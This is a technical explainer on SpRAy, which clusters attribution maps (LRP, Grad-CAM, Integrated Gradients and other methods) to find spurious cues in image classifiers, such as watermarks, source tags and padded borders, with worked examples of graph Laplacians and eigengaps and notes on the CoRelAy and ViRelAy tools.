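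Eriksson and colleagues tested contrastive maps on photographs for which a network gave substantial probability to two bird species. They used Grad-CAM, an attribution method that makes coarse maps from a late layer. On average, the second most probable species had 28.8% of the top two's combined probability. When they blurred everything except the areas with positive relevance for that species, its share rose to 46.1% with ordinary maps and 75.9% with contrastive ones. The contrastive maps were therefore much better at finding what distinguished the two species.

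Iwana and colleagues found a similar advantage for LRP. In each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, they covered a small patch around the pixel most relevant to the second most probable class. With ordinary LRP, covering the patch made that class more probable, which suggests that the patch usually lay on the main object. Covering the patches chosen by Softmax-Gradient LRP lowered the probability most. But this method did poorly on objects that filled the whole picture, and on minor ones such as a bit of chocolate sauce, where the competing classes overwhelmed the target. It could miss a small watermark for the same reason.

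Both methods end by replacing negative scores with zero. Clustering requires leaving out this step, because it removes evidence needed to find bias. Softmax-Gradient maps also have to be rescaled, because they shrink as the target's probability approaches 100%. The target's starting relevance is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only 0.0099 at 99%. Without rescaling, a clustering algorithm might group images by the model's confidence instead of by the features it used.

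### Evidence against a class

A feature can have negative relevance for one class and positive relevance for another. In the small network, h₂ contributes 2 to class A and −1 to class B. The same can be true of spurious features.

Delzer and Bender took photographs of celebrities from the CelebA dataset and put a watermark in the lower right corner of each one, usually making it bolder on smiling faces. A classifier learned to use the watermark. In the heatmaps for "Smiling", a bold watermark has strong positive relevance, and in some pictures the model seems not to use the mouth at all. One picture of an unsmiling person also has a bold watermark. Its heatmap for "Not Smiling" correctly shows positive relevance on the mouth, but it also shows negative relevance on the watermark, which may have been enough to cause a wrong answer.

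An investigator who saw only the positive part of that last map would think the model was working properly. Taking absolute values would keep the watermark in the map but hide whether it counted for or against the class. Keeping the signs is therefore safer for clustering.

When the target's logit is negative, the positive-only rule reverses the signs of the relevance scores, which makes them harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues avoided this by drawing their random classes from the hundred most probable, which ensured that the propagated scores were positive. An investigator explaining the correct class of a badly misclassified image can't select the class this way, so its logit may be negative.

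### The labelled class or the predicted class

The labelled class and the predicted class are the same for a correctly classified image, but they often differ on difficult datasets. The network that Iwana and colleagues used classified 69.63% of ImageNet images correctly, so the choice of which class to explain would affect about three in ten.

The invented dataset has ten marked X-rays without pneumonia. If the model diagnoses pneumonia in all of them, explaining the predicted class shows what led to the mistake, with the mark as positive evidence for "pneumonia". Explaining the labelled class shows what supported the right answer and what counted against it, perhaps with the mark as negative evidence for "no pneumonia".

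Either choice is reasonable, but mixing them causes problems. If the team selects all images labelled "no pneumonia" and explains the class the model predicted for each, it will explain the ten errors for one class and the correct images for another. The errors may then form a cluster only because their target class is different. This effect can be large. In the small network, the same input has the map (5, 0) for one class and (0, 5) for the other.

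The team has two consistent options. It can select images by label and explain that label, but the ten images are then 1% of their class and easy to miss. Or it can select images by prediction and explain that prediction, which would put the ten in the same set as the marked images with pneumonia. A cluster of images with a common mark but different labels would be a strong clue. Selecting by prediction leaves out images that have the label but were predicted as something else, so doing both is worthwhile if time allows.

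Anders and colleagues fix one class of interest and explain it for every sample in the analysis. They print the model's top prediction and the true label's rank above their example pictures, so misclassified images are easy to spot. Contrastive maps can help with misclassified images. In one picture where several bird species were plausible, Eriksson and colleagues found that relevance for the top class concentrated on a few spots in the background, which suggests that the model was not relying only on the bird.

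The choice between training and held-out samples also matters. Some of Delzer and Bender's models classified every minority-group image correctly in training but fewer than 10% of new images in their worst group. These models had apparently memorised the training examples, and maps of memorised images may not show how a model classifies new ones. Held-out images avoid this problem, but they are usually fewer, so a rare group may have only one or two samples.

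### Label leakage

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, object more generally to explanations that depend on a chosen class. If a method picks out the features that support a class and leaves out those that count against it, the class will look more likely than it is. In their example, a patient's hospital notes suggest a 55% chance of readmission, but the chance may seem to be 80% if the explanation leaves out "denies" from "denies chest pain".

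Researchers have proved that when a method explains the true label, the features it ranks highest can predict that label better than the whole input does. When they do, the explanation must be leaking information about the label. Explaining the predicted class does not leak the true label on average, but it can still exaggerate how likely the predicted class is for a particular input.

Jethani and colleagues tested seven methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. They did not test LRP, though it fits their definition of a class-dependent method. With many of the methods, a subset of features predicted the true label better than the full input did. An error in the model that scored the subsets could partly explain this. But the improvement was much smaller with two methods that in theory cannot leak, so leakage is probably the main cause.

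The objection is weaker when every map explains the same class. Jethani and colleagues accept that fixing one class for all samples is useful for learning what raises or lowers its probability. If all 1,000 maps explain "pneumonia", the choice of class cannot account for differences between the clusters. However, the highlighted features do not measure how strong the evidence for pneumonia was.

### Analysing one class at a time

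When an analysis pools several classes and explains each image for its own label, the clusters will tend to follow the classes, which the investigator already knows. The label affects every map, and objects such as zebras and lorries look different and occupy different parts of the picture. A rare cue is also much harder to find in a pooled dataset. If 2% of the roughly 1,300 images in one ImageNet class have a watermark, those 26 images make up 0.002% of the full training set.

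Working class by class also makes the results easier to judge, because a feature can be spurious for one class and valid for another, as Delzer and Bender point out.

Analysing each class separately can miss cues that several classes share. Anders and colleagues found a watermark in the bottom right corner of "carton" pictures that also occurs in other classes. If such a mark appeared in ten images in each of 100 classes, each analysis would include only ten of the 1,000 marked images. After finding a cue in one class, an investigator should look for it in the others. They could also explain "carton" for pictures of other things, to see whether the watermark pushes the model's predictions towards "carton". The algorithm that Anders and colleagues describe allows this because it takes the target class and the samples as separate inputs.

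Cues that the model uses only as evidence against a class are also easy to miss. Suppose a watermark appears only on pictures of class A, and the model uses it only to lower the logit for class B. Maps of the A pictures for class A will give the watermark no relevance, and the B pictures do not contain it. Finding it requires explaining the A pictures for class B or using a contrast between the two classes.

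Explaining every image for every class would cover such cases, but it would take a lot of computing time. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so explaining each image only for its own class takes 1.28 million maps, and explaining it for every class takes 1.28 billion. At 300 maps per second, the smaller set takes about 71 minutes and the larger about 49 days. On the older graphics processor that Gu and colleagues used, which needed 0.18 seconds per map, the two sets would take 2.7 days and more than seven years. A faster compromise is to explain each image for its own class and for the highest-scoring other class. This takes less than two and a half hours at 300 maps per second and covers the classes most likely to swap ranks.

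## How relevance maps are clustered

An investigator who has one relevance map per sample, all computed for the same class, can sort the maps into groups. SpRAy does this with spectral clustering, which links similar maps into a graph and searches for parts with few links to the rest. Lapuschkin and colleagues took most of their settings from von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007).

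K-means is a simpler option, which assigns each map to the nearest of a chosen number of cluster centres. But it works best on compact clusters, and a cue's relevance can vary a lot between maps. If a hospital mark receives anywhere from 10% to 90% of the relevance, the maps form a long chain, which k-means may split. Spectral clustering can keep the chain together because each map resembles the next, even though the two ends differ.

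### Preparing the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid. For a map of 240 by 240 pixels, this reduces 57,600 numbers to 400 and keeps the total relevance the same. However, positive and negative scores in the same cell cancel out. If a cell contains a watermark with a relevance of 3 and an edge with a relevance of −3, it adds up to 0.

A relevance map of a colour image has three scores per pixel, which people often add together to draw a heatmap. Anders and colleagues kept the three scores separate in a test where the spurious feature was the colour of a handwritten digit.

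Clustering compares the maps cell by cell, so the position of a cue also matters. If a mark gets all the relevance but appears in different corners of two images, their maps are as far apart as two maps with nothing in common. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest applying a Fourier transform, which describes a map by the frequencies it contains. The strength of each frequency stays nearly the same when a pattern moves, so the transform could reduce the distance between such maps, but they left this for future work.

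Differences in scale can also distort the clusters. The scores in an LRP map add up to roughly the logit, so an image with a high logit tends to have larger scores. For example, the two-cell maps (10, 0) and (2, 0) both have all their relevance in the left cell, while (0, 2) has it all in the right. But the Euclidean distance between (10, 0) and (2, 0) is 8, while (2, 0) and (0, 2) are only 2.8 apart. Clustering would put the two weak maps together, and the clusters would reflect the model's confidence instead of the features it used.

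Dividing each map by its sum solves this, because the three maps become (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). CoRelAy's *Example Project*, a worked example for a program that runs SpRAy, includes this step. However, it inflates the scores when positive and negative scores nearly cancel, so (3, −2.9) becomes (30, −29). It also reverses the signs of any map with a negative total, so (1, −3) becomes (−0.5, 1.5). Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores avoids both problems and turns these two maps into (0.51, −0.49) and (0.25, −0.75).

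Lapuschkin and colleagues list normalisation as a possible preprocessing step, but the settings they give for PASCAL VOC mention only shrinking the maps. Comparing the clusters' average logits afterwards is worthwhile whichever scaling an investigator uses, because clusters that differ mainly in their logits may only show how confident the model was.

### Linking each map to its neighbours

SpRAy next finds the k most similar maps for each map. The link between maps i and j has the weight

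wᵢⱼ = 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i, or i is among those of j, and otherwise wᵢⱼ = 0

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried using the distances between neighbours in place of the ones, and got very similar results.

Finding neighbours means comparing every pair of maps, which is another reason to work class by class. An ImageNet class with 1,300 images has about 845,000 pairs, while the full training set has about 820 billion.

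The number of neighbours, k, matters more than the weights. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to log n, where n is the number of maps, which gives about seven neighbours for 1,000 maps if the logarithm is natural. The rule comes from a result about points drawn at random from a single connected region. As the number of points grows towards infinity, a k of about this order is enough to keep the graph connected. Von Luxburg suggests log n only as a first guess for very large graphs, and says such results do not really help in choosing k for a finite sample. For smaller graphs, she recommends trying several values.

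If k is too small, the graph breaks up at random and the algorithm returns the fragments as clusters. *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components, and Applications in Data Science* (2017) calls the results "catastrophic" in a test on handwritten digits. It proposes linking each item to a random selection from a larger set of neighbours, which makes each cluster more likely to stay connected without adding links.

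If k, the number of neighbours each map is linked to, is too large, the clustering misses rare cues. In the invented X-ray data, ten of the 1,000 images without pneumonia have the hospital mark. With seven neighbours each, the maps of these ten images can be linked entirely to one another and form a separate group. With ten neighbours each, every marked map must be linked to at least one unmarked map, because there are only nine other marked maps.

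Von Luxburg also describes a stricter graph, which links two items only if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours. It tends not to join dense regions to sparse ones, which could help isolate a small, tight cluster of marked images. But it has far fewer links for the same k, and she knows of no good rule for choosing k for this graph.

### The graph Laplacian

Six maps of two cells each show how clusters appear in the graph. Three have most of their relevance in the left cell: (5, 0), (4.5, 0.5) and (4, 1). The other three are their mirror images, (0, 5), (0.5, 4.5) and (1, 4). Each map's values add up to 5, so total relevance doesn't affect the grouping. With k = 2, each map links to the other two that have most of their relevance in the same cell, so the graph consists of two separate triangles.

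The graph Laplacian is a matrix that describes these links:

L = D − W

W contains the weights wᵢⱼ, and D has each map's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For one triangle, L is

| | (5, 0) | (4.5, 0.5) | (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| (4.5, 0.5) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| (4, 1) | −1 | −1 | 2 |

An eigenvector of L is a list of values, one per map, that L only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. If all three maps in the first triangle have the value 1, each row gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the eigenvalue is 0. If the values are 1, −1 and 0, the rows give 3, −3 and 0, so the eigenvalue is 3. The third eigenvalue is also 3. The second triangle has the same three eigenvalues, so the full graph has the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3.

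The two zeros correspond to the two clusters. For any list of values f, L satisfies

fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The right-hand side adds up the squared differences between the values of linked maps. An eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 makes this sum zero, so any two linked maps must have the same value. The value is therefore constant within each connected part of the graph, but it can differ between parts. This gives one independent eigenvector for each part, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate parts.

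### Reading the eigengap

Real maps rarely fall into completely separate parts. A few images may show both the cue and a clear view of the object, and their maps link the clusters. The eigenvalues that would have been zero then become small positive numbers. The eigengap is the jump from these small eigenvalues to the next one, and the number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters.

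Adding links to the six maps shows how the gap can shrink:

| Graph | Eigenvalues of L |
|---|---|
| Two neighbours each | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| The same, plus one link between (4, 1) and (1, 4) | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |
| Three neighbours each | 0, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 |

With one extra link, the jump from 0.44 to 3 still clearly suggests two clusters. With three neighbours each, every map must have at least one neighbour in the other cluster. The eigenvalues then rise in equal steps, from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, and no longer show how many clusters there are, even though the maps are the same in all three cases.

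Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the effect of overlapping clusters with an example adapted from von Luxburg. They sampled points around four centres, at 2, 4, 6 and 8. When the points had a standard deviation of 0.2, four eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4, they were no longer all zero, but there was still a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue. At 0.8, there was no distinct gap.

*On Learning the Structure of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) gives a theoretical guarantee for spectral clustering that justifies the eigengap better than earlier results did, but the guarantee is for clusters of almost equal size. A spurious feature in 2% of the images would produce one small cluster and one very large one. Investigators most need the guarantee in such cases, but it offers little support there.

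For their analysis, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of the Laplacian:

L_sym = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2)

L_sym is L with each entry divided by the square root of the product of the two maps' numbers of links. In the graph of two triangles, where every map has two links, this halves the eigenvalues, giving two of 0 and four of 1.5. The eigenvalues of L_sym never exceed 2, which makes it easier to compare classes with different numbers of images.

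Von Luxburg prefers another normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹L, because L_sym can misplace items with very few links. D⁻¹L has the same eigenvalues as L_sym but different eigenvectors. The problem should be limited in SpRAy, where every map has at least k links.

### From eigenvectors to clusters

The eigenvalues suggest how many clusters there are, and the eigenvectors show which maps belong to each. SpRAy uses the few eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix. Each row contains one map's coordinates in the spectral embedding.

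For the two separate triangles, one eigenvector can have the value 1 on the left-hand maps and 0 on the right-hand maps, and a second can have the reverse. The left-hand maps then all get the coordinates (1, 0) and the right-hand maps (0, 1). A computer may return mixtures of the two eigenvectors, but maps from the same triangle will still have the same coordinates.

When the extra link joins the triangles, the second eigenvector has the value 1 for (5, 0) and (4.5, 0.5), 0.56 for (4, 1), −0.56 for (1, 4), and −1 for the last two. The sign still separates the groups, and the two maps that connect them have values closer to zero.

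The last step is to run an ordinary clustering algorithm, usually k-means, on these coordinates. Von Luxburg considers the choice of algorithm somewhat arbitrary, because well-separated clusters are easy to find at this stage. The choice can matter when the clusters are less clear.

The embedding usually has too many dimensions to plot, so investigators use t-SNE or UMAP to arrange the samples in two dimensions, keeping similar ones close together. These plots show small groups well, but the distances between groups that lie far apart mean little. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed their t-SNE plots from the links between maps, while Anders and colleagues use the spectral embedding. The plotted groups then match the clusters more closely, because the clusters are computed from the same embedding.

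### What the clusters showed on PASCAL VOC

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the procedure to all 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, using the Fisher vector model and the neural network described earlier. The two models performed almost equally well on horses, but the network was considerably better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.12 compared with 59.99 for the Fisher vector model.

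For "horse", the eigenvalues of the Fisher vector model's maps had gaps after the third and the fourth. The researchers identified four clusters:

- horses with their riders
- upright pictures with a source tag
- wide pictures with a source tag
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding events

The network's maps had their largest gap after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster.

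The researchers had already found the source tag by inspecting heatmaps, so this part of the study tested whether clustering could recover a known cue, and it did. However, they used the αβ rule throughout the network and a mixture of the 0, ε and flat rules for the Fisher vector model, which made that model's maps much coarser. Some of the difference between the two models' clusters could therefore come from the rules.

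The tests described earlier, in which the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture and pasted it onto a sports car, are better evidence because they do not depend on the maps. The maps also changed as expected when the researchers removed the tag. The positive relevance in that corner disappeared, and the rest stayed the same.

They also divided the horse images by whether they had a tag, and measured the proportion each model recognised. The Fisher vector model did considerably better on tagged images, while the tag made little difference to the network.

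The same comparison was misleading for hurdles. Both models recognised more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector model's maps showed relevance on the hurdles. The network's maps showed relevance on the horse and the rider's knees. Many of these pictures show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network was very good at recognising horses in this pose. The Fisher vector model's maps are weaker evidence that it used the hurdles than an edited image would be.

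### Finding other suspicious classes

Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue to decide which to inspect. A low value means that the graph almost splits in two. For the Fisher vector model, "horse" had the lowest value, followed by "boat" and then, after a noticeable gap, "car".

The boat maps showed that the model was mainly recognising water. The boats themselves often had negative relevance, apparently because they hid the water behind them. The model classified an image of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

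Comparing the two models' accuracy would have pointed to different classes. Their accuracy differed most on birds, dogs and sheep, and was similar on horses, boats and aeroplanes.

Not every questionable strategy was clear from the eigenvalues, however. The Fisher vector model also recognised aeroplanes by plain background in the upper part of the picture, especially at the top left. This was visible in the t-SNE plot on closer inspection. Clustering has little to separate when the model uses the same cue for most of a class.

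### Testing the aeroplane padding

For the network, "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps among its smallest eigenvalues. A small cluster of maps had strong relevance along the top and bottom borders, where the researchers had padded the pictures with repeated edge pixels. They tested this cue by making the pictures square in five other ways:

- repeating a mirror image of the picture at the edges
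- cropping the picture instead of padding it
- padding with sky blue
- padding with a random colour
- padding with random noise

On average, all five lowered the score for "aeroplane" on aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it much less than random colours did. Noise also removed the relevance from the border but hardly changed the relevance in the middle of the picture.

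Noisy borders are probably unlike anything in the network's training data, so part of the drop could be a general response to unusual images. The results for pictures without aeroplanes are harder to explain this way. Padding these pictures with a suitable plain colour raised the score for "aeroplane", while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it.

The effect also depended on which borders were padded. About 3,800 of these pictures were wide and needed padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 were tall and needed it at the sides. Plain padding raised the score more in the wide pictures, which fits where relevance appeared in the maps. Together, the tests show that the network used the borders as evidence, but not that it depended mainly on them. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the borders were not its main evidence.

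### Clustering the inputs instead of the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the original photographs to see whether the relevance maps were necessary. The horse photographs formed a single group.

Clustering the aeroplane photographs produced one cluster of aeroplanes flying in a clear blue sky, while the rest mostly showed aeroplanes on the ground. An inspector would have good reason to accept this as ordinary variety. Clustering the relevance maps also separated some of the blue-sky pictures, but the maps showed that the network was responding to the padded borders. Clustering only the photographs would have grouped many of the affected pictures without revealing this problem.

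Clustering the inputs can also produce too many groups. The researchers recorded neural networks playing the video games *Breakout* and *Video Pinball* for about 95 seconds each, and applied SpRAy to more than 900 moments from each game. The screen images formed many small clusters, mostly of moments close together in time, while the relevance maps formed two or three main clusters per game, which matched phases of play. In *Breakout*, one cluster covered the early game, when the wall of bricks was mostly intact, and another covered the end, after the network had dug a tunnel and sent the ball above the wall.

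These results are less surprising than those from the photographs, because consecutive moments in a game are bound to have similar maps. But they show that relevance maps can filter out on-screen changes that have little effect on the model's decisions.

### Ranking classes by how well their clusters separate

Reading eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore introduced a separability score, τ, which measures how well a class's clusters separate in the spectral embedding.

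The score uses Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. If x is the position of a map in the embedding, μₖ the mean of cluster k and μ the mean of all the maps, the two quantities are

S⁽ᵇ⁾ = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

S⁽ʷ⁾ = Σₖ Σₓ (x − μₖ)(x − μₖ)ᵀ

where the inner sum covers the maps in cluster k. The analysis looks for the directions v in which the ratio vᵀS⁽ᵇ⁾v / vᵀS⁽ʷ⁾v is largest. The value reached gives a score R for that clustering.

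In one dimension, R is the spread between clusters divided by the spread within them. Suppose one cluster has maps at 0 and 0.2, and another has maps at 0.8 and 1. The cluster means are 0.1 and 0.9, and the overall mean is 0.5. The spread between clusters is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and the spread within them is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, so R is 8. If the maps at 0.2 and 0.8 move to 0.4 and 0.6, R falls to about 1.1.

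The result depends on the number of clusters, which nobody knows in advance. Anders and colleagues therefore cluster each class several times with different numbers and take the average:

τ = (1/|𝕂|) Σ R(C)

Here 𝕂 is the set of clusterings and C is one of them. Leaving out one cluster at a time shows which cluster is responsible for a high score, because the score falls most when that cluster is left out.

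This definition of S⁽ᵇ⁾ gives every cluster the same weight, whatever its size, which helps to reveal rare cues. For two clusters a distance d apart, the spread between them is 0.5d² if they are equally large. If one contains only 2% of the maps, the overall mean lies close to the larger cluster and the spread rises to 0.96d². Many versions of Fisher discriminant analysis weight clusters by size, which for 1,000 maps would give a spread of 250d² in the first case and only 19.6d² in the second. However, with equal weights, a few odd maps could also raise τ.

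A high τ shows only that the maps for a class form distinct groups, which can happen without a spurious feature. On ImageNet, the class "laptop" had the highest τ because many of its pictures were almost identical. Anders and colleagues also calculated τ for maps of hidden layers and found that it varied considerably from layer to layer.

### Software and the remaining manual work

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes three programs that cover most of the procedure. Zennit computes the relevance maps, CoRelAy clusters them and ViRelAy displays the results. According to the paper, a single computer is generally enough for the clustering, even for a dataset as large as ImageNet.

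CoRelAy's default settings differ from those of the 2019 study in several ways:

| Step | PASCAL VOC study | CoRelAy defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Size of maps | 20 by 20 | Unchanged |
| Neighbours per map | log n | 10 |
| Laplacian | L_sym | L_sym |
| Number of clusters | Suggested by the eigengap | 2 |

The defaults would be risky in a search for rare cues because they do not scale the maps and they use only two clusters, which may be too few to isolate a small group. The worked example therefore adds scaling and runs k-means with two to five clusters. CoRelAy can store intermediate results, so trying another number of clusters does not require recomputing the eigenvectors.

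ViRelAy shows a two-dimensional plot of the samples, coloured by cluster, alongside the eigenvalues. The user selects a group of points and sees the corresponding images, their heatmaps, or the heatmaps laid over the images. ViRelAy supports only image data and requires each map to have the same shape as its image, so maps of hidden layers need a separate display.

Anders, Neumann and colleagues used the programs to repeat the analysis of the Fisher vector model's horse images. In ViRelAy's *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to the same analysis, the k-means clusters reveal little. The user finds the problem by noticing small groups of points away from the rest in the t-SNE plot. The images in one drop-shaped group all have a copyright notice at the bottom, and the heatmaps show relevance on it. Other small groups have different notices. This suggests that differences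 between the notices, as well as the shapes of the pictures, may have split up the tagged images in the 2019 study.

The "bird" images, by contrast, formed one even group. Anders and colleagues say this can be interpreted as a sign that the model had learned a coherent and robust strategy. That interpretation is doubtful, because the Fisher vector model's average precision for birds was only 45.90 in the 2019 study, compared with 80.77 for the neural network. An even group shows only that the maps do not separate clearly, not that the model works well or uses the right features.

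The user still has to choose the settings, decide which groups to examine and work out what the images in each group have in common. Critical Data's *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, a guide to another implementation, advises against using the method with very few samples, which make the clustering unstable, or with very noisy or poorly aligned heatmaps.

The ViRelAy guide uses the heatmaps to check the suspicion that the model relies on the copyright notices. The heatmaps help identify what the images in a group share, but they are not an independent test, because the group was formed from the same relevance scores. To confirm the suspicion, the user has to edit the images and run the model again.

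## How other attribution methods change what clusters can show

SpRAy works with any method that produces one relevance map per sample. Anders and colleagues wrote their version of the algorithm for attribution methods in general and named LRP only as an example. ViRelAy, a viewer they released later, lets users switch between maps from different methods. The clusters depend on the distances between maps, and these distances differ between methods, so a cue can separate the images under one method but not another.

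### Seven methods on one small network

In the table, f is the logit of the target class. The last column shows each method's result for the small network used earlier, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a logit of 5 for class A. The 0 rule of LRP gave the map (5, 0).

| Method | Score for input i | Cost per map | Map for class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | One forward and one backward pass | (5, 0) |
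| Gradient times input | xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ | One forward and one backward pass | (5, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt | A forward and a backward pass per step, often with 50 steps | (2, −3) with x′ = (0, 6) |
| SmoothGrad | Average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over m noisy copies of x | A forward and a backward pass per copy | (4, 0.25) if noise switches off only h₂, in a quarter of the copies |
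| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ) at each position of a late layer | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | None, as there is no convolutional layer |
| SHAP | Average change in f when i is added, over all orders of adding the inputs | Up to 2ᴹ forward passes for M inputs | (4, 1) with absent inputs set to 0 |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with i covered) | One forward pass per region, plus one | (3, 0) with covered inputs set to 0 |

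A gradient map takes about as much compute as an LRP map, and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes about 50 times as much. At the speed assumed earlier for LRP, running Integrated Gradients on all of ImageNet would take about two and a half days.

### What would change the score and what contributed to it

*Interpretability and Explainability*, a 2020 survey, distinguishes two kinds of attribution method. Sensitivity methods measure how strongly the output reacts when an input changes, while salience methods measure how much an input adds compared with a baseline. The gradient is a sensitivity method.

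Suppose a simple pneumonia classifier computes its logit as 3 times the hospital mark plus the signs of disease in the lungs, where the mark is 1 if present and 0 if not. The gradient is (3, 1) for every image, so all the gradient maps are identical and no clustering algorithm can use them to separate the marked images from the others. Gradient times input gives the mark a score of 3 in marked images and 0 in the others, so the maps of the two groups are at least 3 apart.

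In a ReLU network, two images that activate the same neurons have the same gradient map, even if one has a much stronger mark. Gradient maps can therefore separate marked images from unmarked ones only if the mark switches some neurons on or off.

Gradient times input has a close connection with LRP. It gives the same map as the ε rule under three conditions:

- ε is so small that it makes no difference
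- the network consists of weighted sums, ReLUs and maximum pooling
- biases keep their share of the relevance

To see why, write the relevance of neuron j as its value aⱼ times gⱼ, the gradient of the logit with respect to aⱼ. The rule multiplies this relevance by aᵢwᵢⱼ and divides it by the neuron's sum. For an active ReLU, that sum equals aⱼ, so the two cancel and leave aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ. Adding this up over all the neurons that i feeds gives aᵢgᵢ, so the same argument applies to the next layer down.

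A larger ε breaks the equality between the ε rule and gradient times input. With ε = 1 in the lower layer, the small network's map was (2.75, 0.5) instead of (5, 0). An activation such as the sigmoid also breaks it, because the neuron's value no longer equals its sum. Anders and colleagues note that software packages often implement LRP only as the ε rule or gradient times input. Someone who clusters "LRP maps" from such a package may therefore be clustering gradient times input, which is noisy in deep networks.

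### LRP and gradient maps of a Breakout player

The paper that introduced SpRAy includes a direct comparison of LRP and gradient maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks to play *Breakout* and saved each one at 200 stages of training. They gave every saved version the same recorded moments of play, so any change in the maps had to come from the network. For the ball, the paddle and the tunnel through the wall of bricks, they calculated

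r = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (area of screen / area of object)

An object that covers 1% of the screen and receives 5% of the relevance has an r of 5.

After about 40 of the 200 stages, the networks began to dig tunnels at the sides of the wall. LRP relevance on the tunnel rose until about stage 80, then stayed roughly constant. The gradient maps had no weight on the tunnel in any of the six networks. They were strongest near the ball instead of on it, which indicates where the ball would have to be to change the predicted score most.

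The researchers also trained a smaller network that played worse and did not learn the tunnel strategy. Its LRP relevance on the tunnel did not rise, which is good evidence that the earlier rise reflected the strategy and not just the screen's layout.

Some of LRP's advantage, however, came from the rule used at the input. Cleared bricks leave black pixels with a value of zero, so the positive-only rule would have given them no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead used the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. Gradient times input would also have missed the tunnel, because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, which is zero there.

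This experiment compared maps rather than clusters, so gradient maps might still have formed separate clusters for early and late play if they changed elsewhere on the screen. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found the gradient maps more blurred, but blur matters less for clustering than for viewing. Delzer and Bender point out that maps of hidden layers, which people cannot read, can cluster better than maps of pixels.

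### Integrated Gradients and the missing border

The gradient can be zero even when an input contributes a lot. Suppose brightening a hospital mark raises the "pneumonia" logit up to half brightness and has no effect beyond that. For a fully bright mark, the gradient is then 0, and so is gradient times input.

Integrated Gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the image itself. The mark's contribution shows up in the part of the line where the mark is still dim. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the logits of the image and the baseline.

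In the small network, for example, h₂ is zero for the first three quarters of the line from the baseline (0, 6) to the input (1, 2). The gradient for x₁ is 1 on that stretch and 5 on the rest, so it averages 2. Since x₁ rises by 1, its score is 2. The gradient for x₂ is 1 and then 0, so it averages 0.75. Since x₂ falls by 4, its score is −3. The scores add up to −1, the difference between the logit of 5 for the input and 6 for the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the map would be (5, 0).

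Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so any pixel that equals its baseline scores zero. With a black baseline, a black border therefore scores zero however much the model relies on it.

Clustering may still separate the images. Suppose a classifier adds 10 to its logit for a black border and nothing for a white one, with an even change in between:

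| Baseline | Score of a black border | Score of a white border |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −10 |
| White | 10 | 0 |

The two groups' relevance scores differ by 10 with either baseline, but with a black baseline the relevance appears on the images without a black border. Someone inspecting the cluster of black-bordered images would find no relevance on the border and might conclude that the model ignores it. If they had also discarded negative scores before clustering, the difference between the groups would have disappeared.

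Attribution methods often use a baseline of zeros. *Feature salience* (2026), which tests attribution methods on images with watermarks and altered brightness, uses one for Gradient SHAP, a method that combines gradients at random points between the baseline and the image. Many programs subtract the dataset's average colour before classification, so zero represents a medium shade instead of black. A grey border, rather than a black one, could then vanish from the attribution map. Gradient times input has the same problem, as do LRP rules that multiply by the pixel's value in the first layer. The zᴮ and flat rules avoid it.

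DeepLIFT also requires a baseline. It compares every neuron's value with the value it would have for the baseline, and passes the difference back through the network in a single pass. It therefore needs much less computation than Integrated Gradients. But *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) notes that DeepLIFT can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, a problem it shares with some LRP rules.

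Ibrahim and colleagues chose a baseline for which their classifier gave nearly equal probabilities to both classes. They report that the weights and ranks of the top features varied slightly with the choice of baseline. For images, repeating the clustering with at least one baseline of a different colour is worthwhile.

### Occlusion, SHAP and cues with substitutes

Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how far the logit falls. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 regions and needs 197 forward passes. Covering each pixel separately would take more than 50,000.

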